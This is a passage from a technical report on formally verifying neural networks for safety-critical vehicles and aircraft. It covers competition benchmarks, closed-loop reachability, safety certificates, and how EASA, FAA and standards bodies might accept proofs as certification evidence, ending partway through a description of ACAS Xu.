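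Some changes to an image, such as fog, have no simple formula, but a network can learn to imitate them from examples. In one competition benchmark, a generative model takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers that describe a distortion, and produces a distorted digit, which a classifier then labels. The verifier treats the two networks as one. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 instances and found counterexamples for the other 8. The distortion in this benchmark is only a slant. Someone with a good generative model of fog could use the same method, but the proof would cover only the fog that the model can generate.

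### What 1,000 proved images support

A new photograph will almost never lie within 2/255 of any of the 1,000 test images at every pixel, so the proofs for those images will almost never apply to it. But if the test images are independent random draws from the conditions in which the car will drive, the share with a proof estimates the chance that a new image would also be classified correctly throughout its box. If 900 of the 1,000 have proofs, a 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance runs from about 88 to 92 per cent.

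Now suppose that all 1,000 proofs succeed. Let p be the chance that a new image lacks the property. The probability of 1,000 successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.003. The manufacturer can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 0.3 per cent of images lack the property, which is about five images a minute at 30 images per second. To claim a limit of one in a million, the manufacturer would need about three million proofs without a failure.

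An ordinary test with the same images would only check whether the classifier is right on the images themselves, so it would give the same numbers for a weaker claim. The proofs therefore strengthen what the sample shows about each image, but they don't reduce the number of images needed.

The estimate assumes that the images were drawn at random, which is harder to ensure than correct arithmetic. If none of the images shows fog, the estimate doesn't cover fog. Neighbouring frames from one drive look alike, so they count for much less than independent images. An attacker also doesn't pick images at random.

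A proof for the whole operational design domain would avoid sampling, but it would require describing the domain as a set of inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues call the inputs that a network will actually meet the data manifold, and note that it usually has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training images. Without a definition of the manifold, nobody can calculate how much of it those regions cover.

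A verifier can realistically cover a whole input space when the inputs are few and each has a known physical range, as with the five measurements of ACAS Xu. Dividing each range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a fast verifier can work through. Most combinations of distance, angle and speed also describe a situation in which some advice is right. Images have far too many inputs to cover this way, and most combinations of pixel values are noise with no right answer.

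### Why nobody can specify "pedestrian"

A full specification for a pedestrian detector would have the form P ⇒ Q, where P means that the image shows a pedestrian and Q means that the network reports one. Q is easy to write, but nobody can write a formula for P, which would have to recognise every pedestrian from pixel values alone, including one half hidden behind a parked car. Such a formula could replace the network.

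Local robustness avoids the problem by assuming that the label of one image fits the whole box. The assumption is reasonable for changes too small to see, but it fails as the radius grows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every box with a radius of 0.5 contains the same uniform grey image. No classifier can then be robust around both a pedestrian and an empty road, because the grey image would need both labels, and robustness at that radius should not be required.

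One way to recover a meaningful P is to define it over the scene instead of the image. Researchers tried this with a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. They joined it to a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), an image generator trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. P is now a range of positions and headings, which an engineer can understand, and the verifier works with four inputs instead of a whole image.

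The 2026 competition used a version of this network with about 203,000 parameters. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, proving 59 and refuting one. Each property requires the steering output to stay within a margin of a linear formula in the inputs, over a small range of positions. Engineers could use the formula in place of the network when they analyse how the aircraft moves, but the properties don't require the aircraft to stay on the taxiway.

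The proofs also depend on the generator, because they cover every image it can produce from those inputs, and these may be quite different from the images the camera can record. If the generator draws the centre line slightly too far to the left, the proof matches the controller's steering to the wrong position. Two numbers have to represent all variation in the surroundings, so a puddle or another aircraft that was absent from the training images probably lies outside the proof. Engineers can compare generated images with real ones, but that is testing, with the same sampling problem as before. The method is still useful because it separates the question of whether the generator is accurate from the question of how the controller behaves. Once the generator has been shown to be accurate enough for some purpose, the proof establishes how the controller responds to every image the generator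 can produce from those inputs.

### Closed-loop verification

Even if perception always met its specification, the car or the aircraft would not necessarily be safe, because all the properties so far concern open-loop behaviour, meaning a single evaluation of the network. In a closed loop, the network's output moves the vehicle, the movement changes the next input, and the safety requirement applies to the whole sequence.

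The usual method computes a reachable set. The tool encloses all possible starting states in a shape and bounds the commands that the network can output from those states. It then uses the equations of motion to enclose every state that the vehicle can reach before the next command, and repeats. Each enclosure contains some states that the vehicle can't reach, and the next step starts from those too, so the error can grow with each step.

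Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the annual comparison of such tools. Its 12 benchmarks include a car that keeps its distance, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft, and several have more than one version. The verdicts of three of the four tools were:

| Tool | Versions reported | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
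| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

One of CORA's proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers only a reduced set of starting states. The fourth tool, immrax, has results for six versions and models the controller as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. On one pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation where the other three tools produced proofs, although the network was the same and only the assumed timing of its commands differed.

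VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance benchmark, shows how much can depend on things outside the network. Another aircraft is about 130 feet below, and one's own aircraft is descending towards it. Every second, the networks advise the pilot to climb, descend or do neither, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply. The requirement is a vertical separation of more than 100 feet over ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach obtained these results:

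| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot picks the middle acceleration | Pilot picks the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, whether the requirement holds depends on the pilot's choice. Even this property isn't quite the safety requirement, because a near mid-air collision also requires the aircraft to be less than 500 feet apart horizontally. At the end of the ten seconds, they are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so a violation is an early warning of a conflict.

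Closed-loop proofs are limited to much smaller networks than open-loop proofs. No controller in the comparison has more than about a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs, and none uses a camera. The returning tools' verdicts have hardly changed since 2025. The docking benchmark remains unsolved, although simulations suggest that its controller is correct. Its speed limit depends non-linearly on the distance to the other spacecraft, and JuliaReach had to halve the range of initial speeds to prove that the controller obeys the limit.

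Training for robustness can make a controller faster to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. But robustness doesn't guarantee that a controller meets its specification. In a double pendulum benchmark, two controllers had different specifications, and the one labelled "more robust" violated its specification while the "less robust" one met its own.

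### Proofs without a time limit

A reachable set covers a fixed period, such as five seconds for the car that keeps its distance. Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, notes that performance falls quickly as the period gets longer. Proofs for an unlimited period instead use induction, which shows that every safe state leads to another safe state.

A neural safety certificate is a network B that marks out a set of safe states for this purpose. Let x⁺ be the state that follows x under the controller. In one common form, the verifier has to prove for every state x that

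$$B(x)\le 0\Rightarrow x\text{ is safe},\qquad B(x)\le 0\Rightarrow B(x^{+})\le 0 .$$

Under these conditions, a system that starts where B ≤ 0 stays safe indefinitely. The competition's cersyve benchmark has 12 instances of this kind, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each instance combines the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion in a single network, so that an ordinary verifier can check it. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. A counterexample shows only that the certificate fails, since a different certificate might work for the same controller.

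These proofs depend on the equations of motion being right. A related benchmark on quadrotor stability replaces the equations with a small network trained to approximate them. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 instances, but the proofs apply to the approximation.

### A network property derived from a safety requirement

*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, gives an example in which premise 3 holds completely within a stated model. A car drives along a straight road whose edges are 3 metres either side of the centre. The crosswind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and a sensor measures the car's position to within 0.25 metres. A network takes the current reading s′ and the previous reading s, and returns a change c(s′, s) in sideways velocity. The safety requirement is that the car never leaves the road.

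Call the car's last two positions p and p′ and the next one p″. The car moves by its velocity plus the wind, and the network's output changes the velocity. Working this through gives

$$p''=2p'-p+c(s',s)+\delta ,$$

where δ is the change in the wind. The network sees only readings, so write p′ = s′ − e′ and p = s − e, where e′ and e are the sensor errors:

$$p''=\left[c(s',s)+2s'-s\right]-2e'+e+\delta .$$

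The last three terms add up to at most 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75 in either direction. The car therefore stays within 3 metres if the bracket stays within 1.25, which gives the property to verify:

$$|s'|\le 3.25\text{ and }|s|\le 3.25\ \Rightarrow\ |c(s',s)+2s'-s|<1.25 .$$

If the last two positions were on the road, both readings are within 3.25 and the property applies, so the next position is on the road too. By induction, the car never leaves the road.

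Keeping the car on the road is not a robustness property. A controller that always returns 0 is as robust as possible, but a steady wind of 1 would carry the car off the road on the fourth step.

The property must also be translated from metres into the input scale, because the network's designers rescaled readings from [−4, 4] to [0, 1]. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the property turns into two queries about numbers without units. Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of linking the two versions the embedding gap. An engineer who rescales by hand could easily verify the wrong property, so the Vehicle language compiles the queries from a specification written in metres. The limits on the wind and the sensor error remain assumptions, and the manufacturer needs other evidence for them.

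### What VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users state

A verifier can only prove what its input language can express. The competition's older format, VNN-LIB 1.0, described one network with one input and one output. The taxiing benchmark's designers had to add a connection that copied the inputs to the output, because their property compared the two. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a successor in which a query can refer to:

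- several networks, or several uses of the same network
- several inputs and outputs for each network
- values inside hidden layers
- the type of number that each network uses, such as 32-bit floating point

Using a network twice makes it possible to compare its answers in two situations. For example, a braking controller should never brake less because an obstacle is closer. If d is the distance and v the speed, the property is

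$$d_1\le d_2\ \Rightarrow\ f(d_1,v)\ge f(d_2,v).$$

Previously, users had to merge two copies of the network into one file. The verifier couldn't share bounds between the copies, and it analysed a file that nobody would deploy. The number types matter for premise 2 because an applicant can now state which arithmetic a proof is supposed to cover, though the verifier still has to support that arithmetic.

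All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came with a version in the new format, and four in the extended track existed only in that format. Like any format, the new one can't supply the missing definition of a pedestrian. It also has no notation for differential equations, so it doesn't replace a closed-loop specification. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the closed-loop competition still describes its requirements in plain text files.

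### The dispute over robustness proofs

Sceptics argue that a robustness proof rules out the wrong failures. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down, and a guarantee for pixel changes of 2/255 covers neither case. Without an attacker, the exact pattern of pixel changes that would fool the classifier may never occur, while fog and unfamiliar objects occur regularly. The team behind the verifier Marabou proposed the benchmark with slanted digits because robustness to real-world changes is of practical interest but gets less study than robustness to artificial perturbations.

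Defenders reply that robustness is necessary but not sufficient for safety. If an invisible change can alter the classifier's answer, a correct answer on a test image is poor evidence about the next, nearly identical image. Small changes also happen without an attacker. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found a 6 per cent difference in accuracy once it took into account the whole image recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing. A network that was robust to such variations would give more consistent answers across cameras.

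However, local robustness is not strictly necessary for safe perception, because a classifier can lack it at 8/255 and still never receive an image that exposes the fault. Requiring the proof can also mean accepting a less accurate classifier. The competition's CIFAR-10 networks trained for that radius misclassify more than 40 per cent of unaltered photographs, and a car with such a classifier would be more dangerous than one with an accurate classifier and no proof. At smaller radii less accuracy is lost and the defenders' case is better, but a manufacturer would still have to show that changes of that size occur on the road and cause harm.

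The sceptics' objection is much weaker for controllers with only a few measured inputs. Most inputs that the proof covers for such a controller can occur in operation, and engineers can derive the property from the safety requirement, as in the crosswind example.

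## What certification rules ask of a neural network

An applicant with a proof like the one for the crosswind controller still needs EASA or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept it as a means of compliance, even if the verifier has proved the property, the proof holds for the code on board, and the property follows from the safety requirement. Both agencies have accepted proofs about ordinary airborne software for more than a decade, but under a standard that relies on written requirements. A trained network often has no written requirements that fully describe its behaviour.

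### How authorities approve ordinary airborne software

That standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, an international committee wrote it, and both authorities recognise it as the means of compliance for airborne software.

The process starts with the aircraft, before anyone writes code. Engineers list the ways in which each function can fail and judge how serious each failure would be. The most serious one sets the software's assurance level, and the level determines how much evidence the applicant needs:

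| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No safety effect | DO-178C sets no objectives |

The level depends on what the software is used for. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a network that recognises which lamp or other device is connected to an avionics computer. It would need level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting.

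Engineers then write requirements for the software, refine them until a programmer can implement them, and write the code. They record which requirement each piece of code implements, so that an auditor can trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement. They also derive the tests from the requirements.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests exercise. For example, a program might sound an alarm if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level C, one test that sounds the alarm can cover the statement that triggers it. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. Level A requires three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. If the tests never reach some line of code, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose.

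### Which steps fail for a trained network

Engineers can require that a network detect runways, but they can't refine this requirement into instructions that a programmer could follow. Training data takes the place of those instructions. Traceability also fails, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight implements.

Coverage is still easy to measure but is no longer informative. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. A typical program for the example network from the discussion of DeepPoly computes every ReLU with the same line of code, which branches on the sign of the input. With the inputs x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it computes x₃ = 1 and x₄ = −1, so this one run takes both branches, as it would if training had produced useless weights.

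DO-178C still works for the code that carries out a neural network's arithmetic. EASA expects its existing software guidance to cover this code, perhaps with additions for matters such as memory management. An applicant can therefore use conventional methods to show that the aircraft's software implements the given network correctly, but needs other evidence to show that the network behaves acceptably.

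### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

DO-333 is the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods. It permits formal analysis in place of reviews and of many tests, but doesn't oblige anyone to use it. The applicant has to meet three conditions:

- The notation has a precise, mathematically defined syntax and meaning.
- The applicant justifies that the method is sound.
- The applicant states and justifies every assumption behind the analysis.

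Some neural network verifiers could come close to meeting the certification conditions. VNN-LIB 2.0 gives properties a formal syntax, which the older format lacked. Published theorems justify DeepPoly's rules, but an applicant using ERAN's more precise modes would also have to justify the steps that rely on Gurobi. One assumption would be exact arithmetic, so the applicant would have to account for rounding on the aircraft's computer. SobolBox would fail the soundness condition because its developer calls its answers unsound.

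A proof about source code covers the executable program only if the applicant shows that compilation preserved the proven property. Even then, some tests on the real computer are still needed, because analyzing code does not show how the hardware behaves.

A harder obstacle arises when the applicant wants proofs to replace structural coverage. The applicant then has to show that:

- the analysis covers each requirement fully
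- the set of requirements is complete for the intended function
- the code contains no unintended flows of data
- the code contains nothing superfluous.

Nobody can meet the demand for complete requirements for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Local robustness proofs don't provide that specification, however many there are. Even the ten properties written for the ACAS Xu networks leave most of the networks' advice unconstrained.

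A surrogate model, which is a network trained to imitate a slower calculation, is in a much better position. Let g be the original calculation and t the permitted error. The requirement

$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le t\quad\text{for every permitted } x$$

is complete, provided that g itself is right, and if a verifier can handle g it can try to prove the requirement. EASA treats surrogates separately for a related reason. It asks the applicant to record how accurate the reference model is, because every comparison with the surrogate depends on it.

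DO-333 dates from 2011 and contains nothing specific to neural networks. A company could argue that the document's conditions apply to them unchanged, but the certification authority would have to agree.

### Qualifying the verifier under DO-330

An applicant has to qualify a tool if its output replaces a check and nobody verifies that output. DO-330 describes how to do this at five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A compiler or code generator may need TQL-1 because it can put an error into the airborne software. A verifier can only miss an existing error, so it usually needs TQL-5. It needs TQL-4 if the software is at level A or B and the applicant also uses the verifier's proofs to drop other kinds of checks.

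For TQL-5, the applicant describes what the tool has to do in the project and tests the tool against that description in the environment where engineers will use it. Problems with known answers, such as those in the SAT ReLU benchmark, would suit these tests. For TQL-4, the applicant also writes detailed requirements for the tool itself and tests the tool against them.

TQL-5 does not require evidence of how the developers wrote the tool, so in principle even Vibecheck, most of which an AI agent wrote, could qualify, although an authority might want more evidence for such a complicated program. DO-333's soundness condition applies to the method, so a faulty program that implements a sound method could meet it. If the verifier outputs a proof that a small program can check, the applicant can qualify the checker instead of the verifier.

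### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's approach to neural networks is learning assurance, which it defines as systematic action to show "that errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected" and that the network meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, gives the details and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

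Engineers draw the conventional process as a V, with design on the way down and verification on the way up. EASA adds another V for the network:

1. The applicant defines the operational design domain and the requirements for the data.
2. It collects the data and keeps the test set independent of the data used for training.
3. It trains the network and verifies it.
4. It converts the network into a program for the aircraft's computer.
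5. It verifies that program and integrates it with the sensors and the rest of the system.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA applies the concept paper, which isn't law, to individual projects through special conditions and similar documents, and that several manufacturers have already submitted applications. EASA initially accepts only networks that have finished learning before they enter service, and only in components below levels A and B. For networks that learn from unlabelled data, it limits the guidance to level D for now.

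Premise 4 therefore does not hold at present for functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, however good the proof is. A proof would be most valuable for these functions. At level D, an applicant needs comparatively little evidence and may see no reason to pay for a proof.

### Which objectives a proof can meet

EASA uses "stability" and "robustness" differently from researchers. Stability means that the output holds up under fluctuations expected in operation, such as sensor noise. Robustness concerns adverse conditions, including snow, fog, inputs from outside the design domain and deliberate attacks. Local robustness at a small radius is mostly evidence of what EASA calls stability. EASA also wants the size of the perturbation to be representative of the design domain, so an applicant would have to derive the radius from measurements of the camera rather than adopt 2/255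 from the research literature.

The table lists the objectives that matter most here. The last column is an assessment based on the first three premises, and EASA does not rate proofs this way.

| Objective | What the applicant has to show | Methods EASA anticipates | Use of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | A limit on how much worse the network does on new data | Statistical theory, then a check on test data | Irrelevant |
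| LM-10 | The trained network meets its requirements | Tests based on requirements | Helps, where a requirement can be written as a property |
| LM-11 | The learning process is stable | Analysis of changed data, random starting weights and similar causes | Irrelevant |
| LM-12, IMP-09 | Stability over the whole design domain | Normal, edge and corner cases | Can meet it with few inputs, helps with images |
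| LM-13, IMP-10 | Robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases, with formal methods "promising" for the trained network | Helps |
| IMP-06 | Conversion to the aircraft's computer has not damaged the network's properties | "Specific verification methods", such as formal methods | Can meet it, if the analysis covers the final program |
| IMP-08 | Performance of the final program | Measurement on test data | Irrelevant |
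| IMP-11 | The installed program meets its requirements | Tests based on requirements, which are "necessary" | Helps, but cannot replace the tests |

EASA supports formal methods most clearly at LM-13, where it calls them a promising means of compliance but adds that they appear to be "limited to local evaluations". As an example, it suggests using solvers for mixed-integer programs to find adversarial inputs and then retraining the network on them, which is not a proof. It mentions no formal methods for stability, the objective that local robustness fits best. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* went further in 2023 and concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

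EASA uses stronger language for objective IMP-06, but it recommends a proof rather than requiring one. It expects "specific verification methods" to be necessary and gives formal methods as an example. Elsewhere in the same document, it allows the applicant to run both versions of the network on the same test data and compare the results.

IMP-06 also addresses premise 2, by requiring the applicant to state in advance how far the final program's outputs may differ from those of the trained network. A separate analysis of rounding on the device could show that the program stays within this tolerance. A simple limit on the rounding error of a sum would not be enough, because the permitted optimisations include Winograd algorithms, which compute convolutional layers faster by changing the sequence of calculations. EASA adds that graphics processors need hardware guidance that doesn't yet exist.

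Generalisation is a different kind of claim. Let G be the difference between the network's error in operation and its error on the training data. The applicant has to give numbers t and δ such that

$$P(G<t)>1-\delta .$$

The probability is over the training sets that someone might have drawn. A verifier analyses one finished network, so its proofs leave this probability unknown. EASA gives a classical formula for t, in which n is the number of training examples and d measures how many patterns this type of network can fit:

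$$t=\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

As a rough estimate, d can be set to 13,000, the number of parameters in an ACAS Xu network, though the correct value is probably higher. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, t is then about 0.26, so a network that errs on 1 per cent of its training data might err on 27 per cent of new data. Reducing t to 0.01 would take about 1.6 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks, and for now it also accepts limits calculated from a large test set. It commissioned the MLEAP research project to find more practical means of compliance and has published the final report.

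### The US approach

The FAA has not issued a comparable list of objectives. It agrees with each applicant on the evidence, in a document called an issue paper, and plans to write general guidance once it has more experience. Like EASA, it is starting with networks that no longer learn in service and with low-criticality functions.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins submitted a description of the network and its design domain, an account of the data and training, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this kind of evidence can show compliance. The network still had to meet the normal requirements of level D.

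An applicant could propose a proof in the same way, since no general rule requires or excludes one. But the agreement covers only one project, and other companies can't rely on it.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence. A proof would apply directly to two of them, sensitivity and behaviour. Sensitivity is the change in output when an input changes, which a verifier can bound. Behaviour, as the FAA uses the term, includes the output outside the design domain. Test data is scarce there, but a verifier can still prove, for example, that a steering command never exceeds a limit. A proof would not apply directly to the other four, because expected error and level of confidence are statistical, precision compares the output with the data, and data completeness concerns the data itself.

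Advice from NASA is more favourable to proofs than anything in EASA's concept paper. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) include formal methods for specifying, analysing and checking properties in the evidence they consider relevant and necessary. They wrote the report to inform the FAA, which doesn't have to follow it, and they don't say how much evidence would be enough at each level.

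The FAA and NASA are also considering a more flexible route called the Overarching Properties. The applicant argues that the product has three of them, and supports each step of the argument with evidence:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is the behaviour that people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part that the specification doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

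A proof about a network can support Correctness. Intent corresponds to premise 3 and needs a human judgement about what the aircraft should do.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this route to a hypothetical level A system. Networks use three cameras to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the runway's centre line, and an autopilot uses the estimates to steer after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not FAA policy. It shows that researchers are working on arguments for level A, where EASA does not yet accept networks.

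### ED-324 and EASA's rulemaking

A joint standard for machine learning could make these separate agreements unnecessary. Committees at EUROCAE, the European body that develops standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International, its American partner, are writing one that will be published as both ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE collected comments on a draft in August and September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but they missed that date. The EUROCAE committee's page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Its supporting information and use cases are not due until June 2027.

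According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. They also stress that only the published text will be official. An applicant therefore can't yet cite ED-324 as permission to replace a test with a proof.

The FAA objects more broadly that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. Proofs might count for more if the committee took this objection seriously, because a proof is evidence about the finished network, regardless of how the developers trained it. EASA is mainly worried about timing because it wants the standard to support new European rules.

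EASA published the first proposal for those rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and the proposal's summary doesn't mention formal methods. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology. Such rules usually leave the choice of method to separate guidance, so they may neither require proofs nor rule them out.

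EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent during the operation, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Until EASA finalises it, Issue 2 is the latest complete version.

### Standards and law outside aviation

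ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is an international standard devoted to proofs of this kind. Subtitled "Methodology for the use of formal methods", it explains how to select, apply and manage these methods when assessing a network's robustness. The standard is voluntary, so an authority doesn't have to accept a result obtained by following it. An applicant could still cite it as evidence that the method is established.

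Carmakers can use ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. Separate regulations govern the legal approval of cars, so a proof offered under this specification would be part of the manufacturer's own safety argument. ISO/IEC 22440, which covers AI and functional safety more generally, is still a draft. Slides from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, mention an appendix on qualifying AI tools. Judging by its title, the appendix would apply more to the AI agent that wrote Vibecheck than to Vibecheck itself, which is an ordinary program.

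Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". The article names backup systems as one way to achieve robustness and, where appropriate, calls for measures against adversarial examples. It does not mention formal proof, so a provider may submit one, but the proof does not automatically establish compliance.

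An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 requires the European Commission to take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, which is why EASA began its own rulemaking. The Act makes similar arrangements for road vehicles.

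## Aviation cases in which proofs were offered as evidence

The rules allow proofs but don't require them, so premise 4 depends largely on what applicants offer and what authorities accept. Two aviation cases give some idea of this. In ForMuLA, EASA helped study how verifiers could support the approval of a network that predicts bearing wear. In 2017, researchers proved properties of individual networks for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, but others later found that the same networks could let two aircraft collide.

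### The bearing-life network in ForMuLA

EASA and Collins Aerospace ran ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) as a research partnership and published the report in April 2023. Their test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff on the ground can use the estimate to replace a bearing when it is worn instead of at fixed intervals.

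The function has low criticality because a wrong estimate has no direct effect on an aircraft in flight. Its criticality could change depending on how operators use the estimates. Collins wrote in its description for the verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, that the estimates could also allow longer periods between inspections or inform pilots during a flight. An operator who inspects less often because of the estimate has fewer chances to notice that it was too high.

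Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, made the networks and properties available for testing verifiers. There are three convolutional networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and roughly 5,500 to 28,000 neurons. Each takes 400 to 800 numbers, mostly sensor readings from several successive time steps, and returns the remaining life. Let x be a set of readings from the test data and f(x) the life that the network predicts for it. The competition uses three kinds of property:

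| Property | Permitted inputs x′ | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 of the numbers in x change, by a limit set between 5 and 40 per cent | f(x′) stays close to f(x) |
| Monotonicity | Readings shift in one direction from x, by 5 to 20 per cent | f(x′) moves only in the expected direction |
| If-then | Inputs lie in stated ranges | f(x′) lies in an expected range |

If vibration increases as a bearing wears, a monotonicity property could require f(x′) ≤ f(x) whenever x′ has higher vibration readings than x. Since x is a fixed test point, f(x) is a known number, and the verifier analyses only one copy of the network. The braking property discussed earlier is harder to prove because it compares any two distances, so the verifier must analyse two copies.

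The robustness property compares the network's predictions only with each other, so a network that predicts 500 hours for a bearing that will fail after 50 can still be robust around that prediction. The if-then properties can catch such an error because engineers choose the expected range. Robustness also treats errors in both directions alike, although predicting too short a life leads to an early replacement and predicting too long a life can leave a worn bearing in service.

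Even the widest robustness property keeps at least 96 per cent of the inputs fixed. That may be enough to cover a few corrupted readings, but a drifting sensor would affect its readings at every time step, which could be more than 16 inputs.

### Local proofs for a global requirement

An engineer would want the estimator in an aircraft prognostics system to be stable and monotonic for all readings that can occur. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) wrote these requirements as mathematical properties, then replaced each with a set of local properties around the test data points. They used an existing verifier in a two-step method that combines abstract interpretation with simulations to search for counterexamples.

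The method makes the problem manageable, but like the proofs around 1,000 test images, these local proofs give only a statistical estimate of whether the global requirement holds. Kirov and colleagues call their set of points representative. They leave to future work both the experimental evidence for this step and a mathematical limit on the error it introduces.

In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace listed the scalability of verifiers as an open problem and called for more research on networks with many inputs. Scalability is largely no longer a problem for the properties in the competition, since seven tools settled all of them in 2026 with an average time limit of just under six minutes per instance. An engineer would still need to judge the 17 counterexamples they found, because a network that changes its estimate after a 40 per cent change in several readings may be behaving sensibly.

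### What ForMuLA established about means of compliance

EASA and Collins Aerospace found formal methods useful for stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and used statistical methods to check data quality. Their report recommends no specific verifier or method.

Sources differ in how strongly they state this result. EASA wrote in its announcement of the report that the project had identified some formal methods as "efficient means of compliance" for objectives in the concept paper. A month after the report came out, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace used the more careful phrase "anticipated means of compliance" in a talk (Cofer 2023, in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite ForMuLA as an example of using formal methods for compliance, and read EASA's guidance as advocating this use.

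Cofer's wording fits the guidance best. An anticipated means of compliance is a method that EASA expects could work, but an applicant would still need EASA's agreement to use it. ForMuLA demonstrated the use of formal methods for stability, but Issue 2 of the concept paper, which EASA completed the following year, still doesn't mention that use. EASA also passed ForMuLA's results to its MLEAP research project. ForMuLA is therefore good evidence that EASA's specialists take such proofs seriously, but much weaker evidence that EASA would approve a product because of one.

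### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises an uncrewed aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers modelled each encounter as a Markov decision process, in which every action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. From this model they computed a score for each piece of advice in each state. In flight, the system looks up the current state and gives the advice with the best score.

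The table of scores is too large for the computers on board. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the full computation produces hundreds of gigabytes of data. Even a table about 180 times coarser takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table. A set of 45 networks with about 13,000 parameters each takes about 2.3 megabytes when the parameters are stored as 32-bit numbers.

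A state consists of seven quantities. Five of them are inputs to the network:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
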